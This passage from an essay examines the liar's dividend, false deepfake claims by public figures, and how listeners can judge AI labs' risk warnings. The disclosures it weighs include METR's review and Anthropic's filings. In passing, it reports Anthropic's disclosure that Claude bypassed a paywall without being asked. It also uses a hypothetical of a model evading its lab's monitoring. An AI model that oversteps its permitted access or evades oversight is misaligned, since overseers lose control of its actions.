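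The politicians scored about 4.2 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability after calling the video a deepfake, and 3.0 after apologising. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. On a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 meaning undecided, they rated it about 4.7 on average, compared with 3.7 after the apology.

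The gap in leadership ratings is about 1 SD, ten times the lead over an apology in Study 3. Several differences between the experiments might explain why it is so much larger.

What the politician apologised for matters most. Someone who apologises for appearing drunk at work admits to something that bears directly on competence, whereas an apology for an offensive remark may win back some respect. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician kept quiet, so we can't tell whether the deepfake claim raised the ratings or the apology lowered them. I expect much of the gap comes from the apology, and their analysis gives some support for that.

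Grohmann and colleagues estimated that doubt about the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points between the two groups. The remaining 1.0 came from something else, probably the admission of drunkenness. The 0.20 points amount to 0.16 SD, about the size of the dividend that Schiff and colleagues found for text. The estimate is uncertain because Grohmann's team assigned the politician's statement at random but not the doubt, so people who already thought well of the politician may have been quicker to call the video fake.

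The participants also differed. After the researchers removed careless answers, 182 people remained. Their average age was 30, and 63% were students. They had probably never heard of Phelan or Comey, could not vote for either, and were judging slurred speech in a foreign language. With little else to go on, they had good reason to give weight to what the politician said. A Texan who had watched Phelan for years would have had more to compare the clip with.

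The denial was not the only source of viewers' doubts. Even those who read Phelan's apology, in which he accepted that the video was real, gave it an average of 4.1 on the manipulation scale, near the undecided midpoint. Either these viewers were ready to doubt any odd-looking clip by 2024, or the question raised the doubt, since it came just after a definition of deepfakes.

Both studies show that falsely calling a video a deepfake can sometimes help a politician, which looked doubtful in 2021. How much it helps compared with a politician's usual alternatives remains uncertain, because Grohmann and colleagues compared it only with an apology, and Schiff and colleagues never compared it with a plain denial of a video. Unlike in Study 3, the false claim did not measurably lower trust in the media compared with the apology, but an experiment with 182 people would probably miss a drop as small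 as Study 3's. People who thought the video was fake did trust the media less (r = −0.20), but they may have distrusted the media beforehand.

### When public figures blame AI

To call a real case an example of the liar's dividend, people have to establish that the story is true, that the denial is false, and that the denial helped the person who made it. Few of the well-known cases meet all three conditions. In an experiment, the researchers already know that the first two are met.

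The clearest case of a head of state falsely calling real footage fake concerned a trivial event. In September 2025 a video showed someone dropping a small black bag and a long white item from an upstairs window of the White House. Donald Trump told reporters that it had "got to be fake" because the windows were heavy and sealed (Price, 2025, *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI*). Hours earlier, the White House had told several news outlets that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's version of the story. Newsday (2025) reports that Hany Farid, a deepfake expert, found the shadows, including that of the falling bag, physically consistent. He also found no watermark, but this is weak evidence because many fakes have none.

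Trump then described the liar's dividend himself: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." The remark shows that he knows of the tactic, but not that it works. This episode could hardly have shown that, because a maintenance worker with a rubbish bag is not a scandal and the president's own staff had already vouched for the video.

Companies can use the same excuse. Tesla tried it in court in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, according to *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), an article on a Greek technology site (Βλαχάκης, 2026). Tesla's lawyers argued that statements Elon Musk had made on camera at a 2016 conference might be deepfakes, since famous people are frequent targets. The recording had been on YouTube for years. The argument is a clear example of informational uncertainty, because it would cover every recording of any famous person. The judge called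 it deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath, but the public has no power to make a person say whether he spoke the words in a recording.

In October 2026, protests in France over living costs turned into rioting and looting, and Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. Emmanuel Macron replied that "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France" were circulating. His remarks were at least partly true. He did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

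Such images did exist. One widely shared image seemed to show an elderly couple whom rioters had robbed and stripped to their underwear. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) identified it as AI-generated on the day Macron spoke, and Summers later reported in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* that it carries Google's SynthID watermark. Lee and Summers found in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* that other supposed riot footage was either AI-made or old and unrelated.

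Macron never denied that the riots had happened, so he was not claiming a liar's dividend in the strict sense. But a true statement about some images can still cast doubt on others. The newsletter *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point and suggests that officials who call footage fake should name the clip, give a method that others can repeat and correct themselves if they are wrong. That seems a sensible test, and the fact-checkers' claim passes it while Macron's does not. Dastis's remark about old photos may have been accurate too, and statements like these are useful to politicians because nobody can show that they lied.

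In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, and he had trouble convincing people that he was alive. In footage of him speaking, one hand seemed to have six fingers, which used to be a common error in AI pictures. He responded with a video from a café in which he held up both hands and invited viewers to count his fingers. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, told a user that this video was also a deepfake, NDTV reports.

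There is good evidence that the café video was real. PolitiFact (2026) matched the beams and shelves behind Netanyahu to those in a video the café's designers posted in September 2025. Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of AI in the sound or the pictures. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their analysis but found that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, which undercut a claim that the footage was from 2024. Βλαχάκης mentions a detection tool that rated the video "96.9% AI", a false alarm that gives doubters a precise-looking number.

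BOOM (2026), an Indian fact-checking outlet, writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. That describes the loudest accounts on social media, and accounts that post about a sixth finger are not a fair sample of the wider public. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the public thought he was dead. The case does show that doubt about recordings also harms honest people. It may harm them more than it helps liars, since a liar only has to create doubt, while an honest person has to remove it. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that the risk "cuts both ways". His colleagues had already found that an Israeli-backed campaign had itself used AI videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

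### Partisanship as a rival explanation

People who hoped Netanyahu was dead had a reason to see six fingers on his hand. Perhaps people call footage fake when they dislike what it shows, and AI only gives them an excuse. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, argues this about Sudan, where the army under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan has been fighting a paramilitary force under Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, since April 2023. AI fakes were still rare in Sudan when Mohamed wrote, but accusations of fakery were common.

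Her first case is a clear attempt to claim a liar's dividend. In the summer of 2023, someone leaked an authentic recording in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others expressed embarrassing views about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol posted a statement that his rivals had made the recording with AI, and added that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. He used both strategies that Schiff and colleagues describe.

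Mohamed read 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement. Commenters rejected his explanation in 91.4% of them and accepted it in 1.9%. About a third of the reasons they gave were that AI could not have produced the recording, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Other commenters said he should answer for his words, or that his reputation made him impossible to believe. A few told him he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking, which is the argument Harris makes about videos of platitudes.

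Ardol's failure qualifies the experimental findings. He had a bad reputation and an audience that knew him, whereas participants in the experiments judged politicians who were retired or foreign. But the most common reason for disbelieving him was that AI in 2023 could not reproduce slang and overlapping voices. It may well be able to now, so a politician who made the same excuse in 2026 would meet fewer people who could confidently say that such a fake was technically impossible.

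In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted an AI-made recording in which Burhan seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% rejected the post and 9.4% accepted it. Only about 10% of the reasons given involved AI or fakery. The largest group, 37%, attacked Gould and his motives, and another 16% accepted that the voice was Burhan's and defended what he said. Most of these commenters would presumably have rejected a genuine recording of the same conversation just as firmly.

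In the third case, supporters of the army spread the story early in the war that Hemedti was dead and that any footage of him alive was made with AI. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed 557 people about it. Of the 378 who had seen a later video of him, 52.6% thought it was real, and the rest thought it was fake or were unsure. A third of all respondents said they had been happy to hear of his death.

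Commenters despised Ardol and dismissed his AI excuse, while nearly half of those who had seen a real video of Hemedti doubted it, at a time when many wanted him dead. This fits the pooled studies of headlines, in which people doubted news that suited the other side, whether or not it was true. The two cases are hard to explain by a general loss of faith in recordings, which should have helped Ardol as much as it hurt Hemedti.

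Mohamed's evidence is thin in places, as she acknowledges. People who comment on political posts are more partisan than people who only read them, and sorting comments by likes favours views that are already popular. The commenters were not asked whether they believed the recording, so she had to interpret each comment, and her label "distrusting" covers both doubt about the recording and anger at the person who posted it. The Hemedti figures come from a survey and the Ardol figures from comments on X, so the difference between them may partly reflect who took part.

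Partisan loyalty can't fully explain the results of the American experiments, because claims of misinformation also raised support for politicians outside their own party. Oppositional rallying raised support by 0.28 SD in the politician's own party and by 0.17 SD in the opposing party, with no sign of a backlash. Informational uncertainty also raised support among independents. Part of the effect may be that people soften when they hear the other side of a story.

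However, a war arouses much more loyalty than retired politicians do, so partisanship probably accounts for a larger share of the dividend when the stakes are higher. An AI company that calls a leaked video fake has customers but few partisans, so it would have to rely mainly on creating uncertainty about whether the video is real. That strategy failed against video in both American tests. It worked on German students in 2024, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

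## When a listener has reason to believe an expert or a lab

Most AI-risk warnings rest on testimony rather than recordings, so they depend on how far people are justified in trusting the speaker. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how much support testimony needs.

### Does a speaker's word need support?

In his 1748 essay on miracles, David Hume argued that people are right to believe witnesses only because they have found that what witnesses say usually matches the facts. On this view, testimony is a sign of what happened, as smoke is a sign of fire. The listener also has to weigh the witness's reliability against the improbability of the story. Hume mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume says he "reasoned justly" because strange events need strong testimony.

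Someone hearing for the first time that AI might take over is in much the same position as Hume's prince. Hume added that frost did not contradict the prince's experience, since he had never been anywhere cold. An AI takeover likewise lies outside everyone's experience. A listener who follows Hume will want more than one person's word for it, but has no grounds to rule it out.

Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, replied in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe each other. If trust came from experience, he argued, small children would be the most sceptical people alive. Reid held that a speaker's word deserves belief unless the listener has some reason to doubt it. C. A. J. Coady revived this view in *Testimony* (1992) with an objection to Hume's appeal to "our" experience of witnesses. If "our" experience means what one person has checked, it is far too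 little to support everything that person believes on other people's word. If it means what everybody has checked, the person knows about it only from testimony, so the argument is circular. The objection applies well to AI labs, because hardly anyone has compared a lab's statements with the facts, and most people know about the labs' honesty only from what they have read.

Elizabeth Fricker took a position between these two in "Against Gullibility" (1994). She accepts that nobody can justify trust in testimony as a whole from their own experience, but denies that this gives anyone a right to believe a particular speaker. She argues that listeners should watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or lacks competence on the subject. They need not do so consciously, as long as they would notice if something were wrong.

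Widespread fakes affect the three positions differently. Hume held that we should believe each kind of testimony according to its record of accuracy. On his view, anonymous clips deserve less trust as fakes multiply, but a report on METR's website deserves as much trust as before if such reports are still as reliable.

For Reid and Coady, listeners owe trust by default to people who are telling them something. That default does not cover a cloned voice of Hinton, because Hinton himself is not telling anyone anything, so a listener needs some reason to think that he is really speaking. It is hard to say how much reason. If the mere existence of fakes were grounds for doubt, the default would disappear. It seems sensible to count fakes as a reason for doubt only where a forger could easily have made the message and would have wanted to.

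Fricker's position looks the most vulnerable, because AI can imitate a sincere tone of voice or a thoughtful pause. But the loss is small, since the lie-detection experiments behind Levine's theory suggest that these signs were never much use. Listeners can still check who published a statement, what the speaker gains from it, and whether better-informed people have objected.

The three positions disagree about whether to believe a stranger who gives directions to the station, but much less about whether to believe a company that warns about its own product, because the company's interest gives even a follower of Reid a reason for doubt. All three philosophers would then want some way to judge the company.

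### Channel, speaker and content

A person who watches a video of Hinton warning about superintelligence could doubt whether it is really Hinton (the channel), whether he is honest and knows enough about the subject (the speaker), and whether his claim is true (the content). Settling one of these doubts does not settle the others. For example, the claim could be true or false whether or not the video is real.

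Fakes directly affect only doubt about the channel. They can affect the other two doubts indirectly, for example if fabricated data fools an expert or, as Rini fears, if speakers grow careless once recordings can no longer be used to catch them out. But doubt about the channel is much easier to settle than the other two.

### What forgers take away from a warning

An invented example shows how much the channel matters. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab's newest model can evade the lab's own monitoring. The lab would issue a warning half of the time if this were true, and a quarter of the time if it were false, out of caution or to get attention. The likelihood ratio of the warning is 0.5/0.25, or 2, so the warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 and the probability from 10% to about 18%.

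An independent evaluator who has studied the model would also warn half the time if the claim is true, but only 5% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 0.5/0.05, or 10, so the evaluator's warning raises the probability that the claim is true to 53%.

Now suppose that forgers would put out such a warning in the speaker's name 10% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. A listener who cannot tell forged warnings from genuine ones has to use

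likelihood ratio = [φ + (1 − φ)a] / [φ + (1 − φ)b]

where φ is the chance of a forged warning, and a and b are the chances that the real speaker warns if the claim is true and if it is false. The company's ratio falls from 2 to 1.7, which gives 16%. The evaluator's falls from 10 to 3.8, which gives 30%.

| Who seems to be warning | No forgeries | Forged 1% of the time | Forged 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
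| Company (a = 0.5, b = 0.25) | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| Independent evaluator (a = 0.5, b = 0.05) | 53% | 49% | 30% |
| Perfect witness (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 100% | 85% | 38% |

Forged warnings reduce the credibility of the most reliable witnesses most. The evaluator's warning was valuable because the evaluator rarely warns without cause, but forgers now issue baseless warnings in its name. If forgers put out such a warning 10% of the time, even a witness who never raises a false alarm can raise this listener's belief to only 38%. The company loses little credibility because the listener gave its word little weight to begin with.

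A listener who confirms that a claim came from the evaluator can again give it a 53% probability, and an imperfect check does nearly as well. If the evaluator publicly disowns nine out of ten forgeries within a day, a listener who waits a day faces an undetected forgery only 1% of the time and can give the claim 49%. Organisations with a website and a press office can disown a fake quickly, so a 10% chance of forgery is probably far too high for a listener who checks, though it may be about right for someone who only sees a clip in a feed.

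### Tests for a novice

Even when listeners know that a warning really came from a particular expert or lab, they still have to decide whether to believe it. Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) identifies five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what other experts think of them, their interests, and their track records.

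A novice can rarely judge the arguments directly, because they rest on claims that only experts can assess. She can notice whether one side answers the other's objections, but Goldman warned that a speaker may seem to win by being polished. Language models have weakened this evidence further, since anyone can now get a fluent reply to any objection in seconds.

Agreement counts only to the extent that the people who agree would have noticed a mistake. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds nothing, because they would agree whether he was right or wrong. The signatories of open letters about AI fall somewhere between such followers and independent witnesses. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and over 100 others warned that organisations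 had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They all signed one text, and some of them sell security products. If a company would sign 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, its signature has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

Appraisal by other experts includes prizes, appointments and reviews. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, which is excellent evidence that he understands them, but weaker evidence about how well companies and governments will control them. Evaluators such as METR appraise labs' claims in detail. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey of model use that Anthropic relied on had problems, including its sample size and framing.

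Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because anyone can later check some statements that only an expert could make, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. The gravest AI-risk warnings can't be checked in time, because an AI takeover would confirm them only when it was too late to act. Warnings with a date are more useful. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet. But even this warning could be disputed in September 2027, because it is about what AI might be able to do.

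Forecasts about the speed of AI research can already be tested to some extent. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was surprised that this surprised so many people, including METR's own staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.) People who warned of faster progress deserve some credit, but this is only one forecast, and METR says the true figure could be nearer 1.3.

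Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argued that ordinary citizens with an internet connection can judge scientific testimony quite well. Her criteria are expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility, meaning accountability to others who study the same question. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, earlier deception and quoting opponents misleadingly. Irresponsible speakers avoid peer review, or keep repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Anderson says citizens should then check whether the trustworthy experts agree.

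In Anderson's main example, climate change, the last step is easy because experts agree. AI experts have reached no such consensus about catastrophe, so listeners judging these warnings have to rely mostly on her other criteria. Accountability is the most helpful addition to Goldman's list, because a novice can see whether speakers let others check their work even if she cannot check it herself.

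Her method depends on citizens checking credentials and conflicts of interest online, and fakes make this weakness worse because a forger can invent an expert with a photograph, an institute and a list of papers. Goldman's tests have the same problem. They are safest to use on people and organisations with a long public history, which is hard to forge.

### Admission or advertisement?

A company's warning about its own technology may seem credible because it goes against the company's interests. American courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some that went so strongly against the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. Calling its own product dangerous can frighten a company's customers, invite regulation and help people who sue. It also makes governments harder to reassure. Axios' *OpenAI gets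 cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while they assure governments that their models pose no unacceptable risks.

The same warning may also be an advertisement, because a machine that could do terrible damage must be very capable. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. The restriction probably cost OpenAI some sales, but it also advertised the model's power to potential customers. Critics add that labs issue warnings to get rules that suit them.

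In the invented example, the two readings differ in how often the company would warn if there were no danger. If warnings are admissions that hurt the company, that might be 5% of the time, and its warning raises the probability of danger to 53%, as the evaluator's does. If warnings are good for business, it might be 50%, the same as when the danger is real, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A listener who thinks the two readings equally likely should use the average, 27.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and a probability of danger of 17%. A one-in-two chance that a warning is advertising therefore removes most of its value as evidence.

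If a warning is motivated by advertising, it isn't evidence for or against the danger, so the listener's estimate stays at 10%. People who dismiss a danger because a company profits from describing it are making a mistake, since other evidence may support it well.

The content of a warning often shows which reading fits better. Claims that a model is astonishingly powerful flatter the company much more than reports that a model misbehaved or that the company's safeguards failed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to one such report, in which Anthropic says that Claude, without being asked, bypassed a paywall to get vote counts from Georgia during an internal project. That disclosure seems unlikely to attract anyone. Sacrifices a company has already made are also better evidence than ones it might make.

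### Weaknesses that the labs will not describe

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) says the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the algorithms and will not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

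Deepfakes are irrelevant here because the channel is about as secure as one could ask. OpenAI carries the same statement on its own site, with the order of the two companies' names reversed. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". A forger would have had to get into several company and government websites in the same week.

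The speakers do well on some of Goldman's tests. They have a record in this field, since Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Outsiders could check some of this work. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that anyone can test an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours to see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because, although a computer can verify a proof, human experts often still have to make sure that the theorem is stated correctly.

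The discovery also has strong support from other experts. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NSA and the NCSC both specialize in codes, so their staff are far better placed than a journalist to recognize an unfounded claim.

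These endorsements are less independent than they look. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how the agency had verified it. If the NCSC only accepted the NSA's judgment, its agreement adds little. The two companies also say they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, so their statements and the official ones were partly coordinated.

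The agencies have an interest too, because they have urged organisations for years to move to post-quantum cryptography. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any suggestion that Britain's deadlines were optional, and the NCSC said the American advisory reinforced the need to act. The NCSC did not bring the deadlines forward, and the highest-priority systems still have until the end of 2030. Helping an agency's campaign doesn't make a discovery less real, but a listener should expect the agency to welcome it.

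Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move takes money and engineers' time, and it would make little sense if the weaknesses were imaginary. This makes the announcement look more like an admission than an advertisement, although it also publicizes the ability of both companies' unreleased models to do original cryptography.

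Together, this is good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist. The reassurance that there is no immediate threat is less well supported. Officials who feared a panic would say this whether or not it was true, so their statement is only weak evidence. The companies' timetable offers some support, since they would be unlikely to give themselves until mid-2027 if they expected attacks in January.

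Outsiders can sometimes check a claim even when the method is secret. If the labs could break a widely used signature scheme in practice, they could prove it by forging a signature on a sentence that outsiders chose, without showing how. They have offered no such proof, perhaps because the weaknesses are still theoretical, which would fit the reassurance, or because even a demonstration would help attackers.

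The public could also misunderstand a genuine warning. Two days before the official warning, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack on post-quantum cryptography. The NSA did not say whether its warning referred to that work, and Whitehouse had to explain that the two were "not in the same ballpark".

### An evaluator whose evidence readers cannot see

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on its own website in November, so this channel is also secure. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Its staff spent over eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews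 and had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

Readers can inspect part of the case. On Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The published numbers therefore support a speed-up, but its size is quite uncertain. METR's central estimate also depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so the redactions probably do not hide a single decisive fact.

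Anthropic could cut confidential information from the assessment, but METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. The arrangement had been weaker for METR's short summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. METR (2026) says Anthropic could review and edit that text before METR approved it. Readers cannot tell what an edit has changed, though they can see the gap left by a cut.

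METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. On its home page, METR names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as other past partners that have given it access. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a motive to be polite, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

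METR's record suggests that politeness has not had much effect. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, and in November it thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, though the company said they had not. Its staff had also not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and witnesses are usually more credible when they report something they did not expect.

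Redaction weakens accountability the most of Anderson's tests. Concern for its reputation keeps METR careful because colleagues can catch its mistakes, but nobody outside can catch a mistake in the redacted part. METR also reached its own judgement, but based it largely on data and interviews that Anthropic provided.

In a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, writes that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. She refuses to give the committee the unredacted report and accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply the same day, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asks for a copy in confidence by 11 December and says that Anthropic's reasoning adds to concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

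Byrne's request is reasonable on Anderson's criteria. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That is a reason to keep it from rivals, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a parliamentary committee that promises confidentiality. The committee's members are novices too, but they could ask experts who do not depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

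Anthropic's agreement with METR looks like an admission, but it was also good news for investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock-market filing, says that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A finding that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research is therefore both a warning to the public and a sales pitch to shareholders.

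What Anthropic said in August is hard to explain as advertising, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

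A company that only wanted attention would have rounded the figure up to two. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and a figure of two would have made it harder to say that the company was still below it. The same lab can therefore gain from exaggerating its progress to one audience and understating it to another. Listeners have to ask what the lab stood to gain or lose from each statement, and they can't judge that from its general honesty.

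### Warnings under securities law

Listeners seem to have reason to believe the warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue a company if its registration document contains a material falsehood or omission. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The document is on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator, so readers can check that it is genuine.

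But shareholders who lose money sue over risks that a company left out, and hardly ever over risks that it described too grimly, so lawyers advise companies to list everything. In the terms of the example, b is high, because the filing would mention catastrophe even if the chance were tiny. Much of the wording is also too cautious to be false. For instance, Anthropic writes that more autonomous systems "could" take harmful actions without human intervention, which would be true at almost any level of risk.

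The length of the warnings is slightly more informative. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, while Ortutay counts 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's, when it went public, at 15,600. Lawyers' caution alone should produce a smaller gap. But the second-longest section in her comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to the quantum computing company Quantinuum, so companies with unfamiliar technology may write more.

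Mills calls these some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of such listings, whereas Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as an ordinary problem, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since Mills compares the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. A novice can make Mowshowitz's comparison too. If a company describes a danger more mildly to potential investors than it does elsewhere, she should ask which version its staff believe.

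Legal liability adds the most credibility to specific statements about what has already happened, such as revenue, contracts and incidents, because these can be shown to be false. It also adds some credibility to reassurances. Investors could sue over a false claim that a safeguard was in place, so Anthropic has more reason to be careful about making that claim in the filing than on its blog.

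## How politicians and forgers discredit warnings about AI

People who want the public to ignore an AI-risk warning can claim that its evidence is fabricated, that the speaker profits from the warning, or that the speaker is an alarmist. If fakes make people disbelieve warnings, at least one of these claims should work better now than it would without synthetic media.

Calling a recording fabricated works better than it used to, as with the hypothetical video of the AI company's staff meeting. Less has changed for written evidence because forging a memo or a chat log never took much skill, although language models have made long, consistent forgeries easier to produce.

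The charge that a speaker profits from a warning does not depend on fakes. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition one day a week. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to people who warn about AI. The story does not help a sceptic show that the warnings are wrong, though, because the bootleggers' profits have no bearing on whether alcohol does harm.

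Accusations of alarmism are older than deepfakes. Donald Trump called global warming a hoax on Twitter in 2013, four years before the word "deepfake" appeared.

| Dismissal | What it puts in doubt | In a world without synthetic media | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is fabricated | Whether the incident happened | Weaker against recordings, nearly as strong against text | Original files, logs, an outside investigation |
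| The speaker profits | Whether the speaker is honest | Just as strong | Costly actions, agreement from people who gain nothing |
| The speaker is an alarmist | Whether the speaker judges danger well | Just as strong | Forecasts that others can check |

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

The longest-running attack on AI-risk warnings in 2025 and 2026 came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also mainly blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

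Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue to comply, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would have to spend twice its revenue. The allegation is that a large company can frighten legislators into passing such a law and get rid of its smaller competitors at little cost to itself.

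Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His reply addressed a suspicion of political hostility more than the charge of regulatory capture. A week later, Dario Amodei answered that charge more directly, saying that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. The California safety law that Anthropic had supported also imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took the company's side, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

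The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge that this particular law crushes startups, but a weaker answer to the "permissioning regime" Sacks said he feared in March 2026, in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips abroad. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site that quotes his podcast remarks approvingly, Sacks also thought Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to keep out future competitors.

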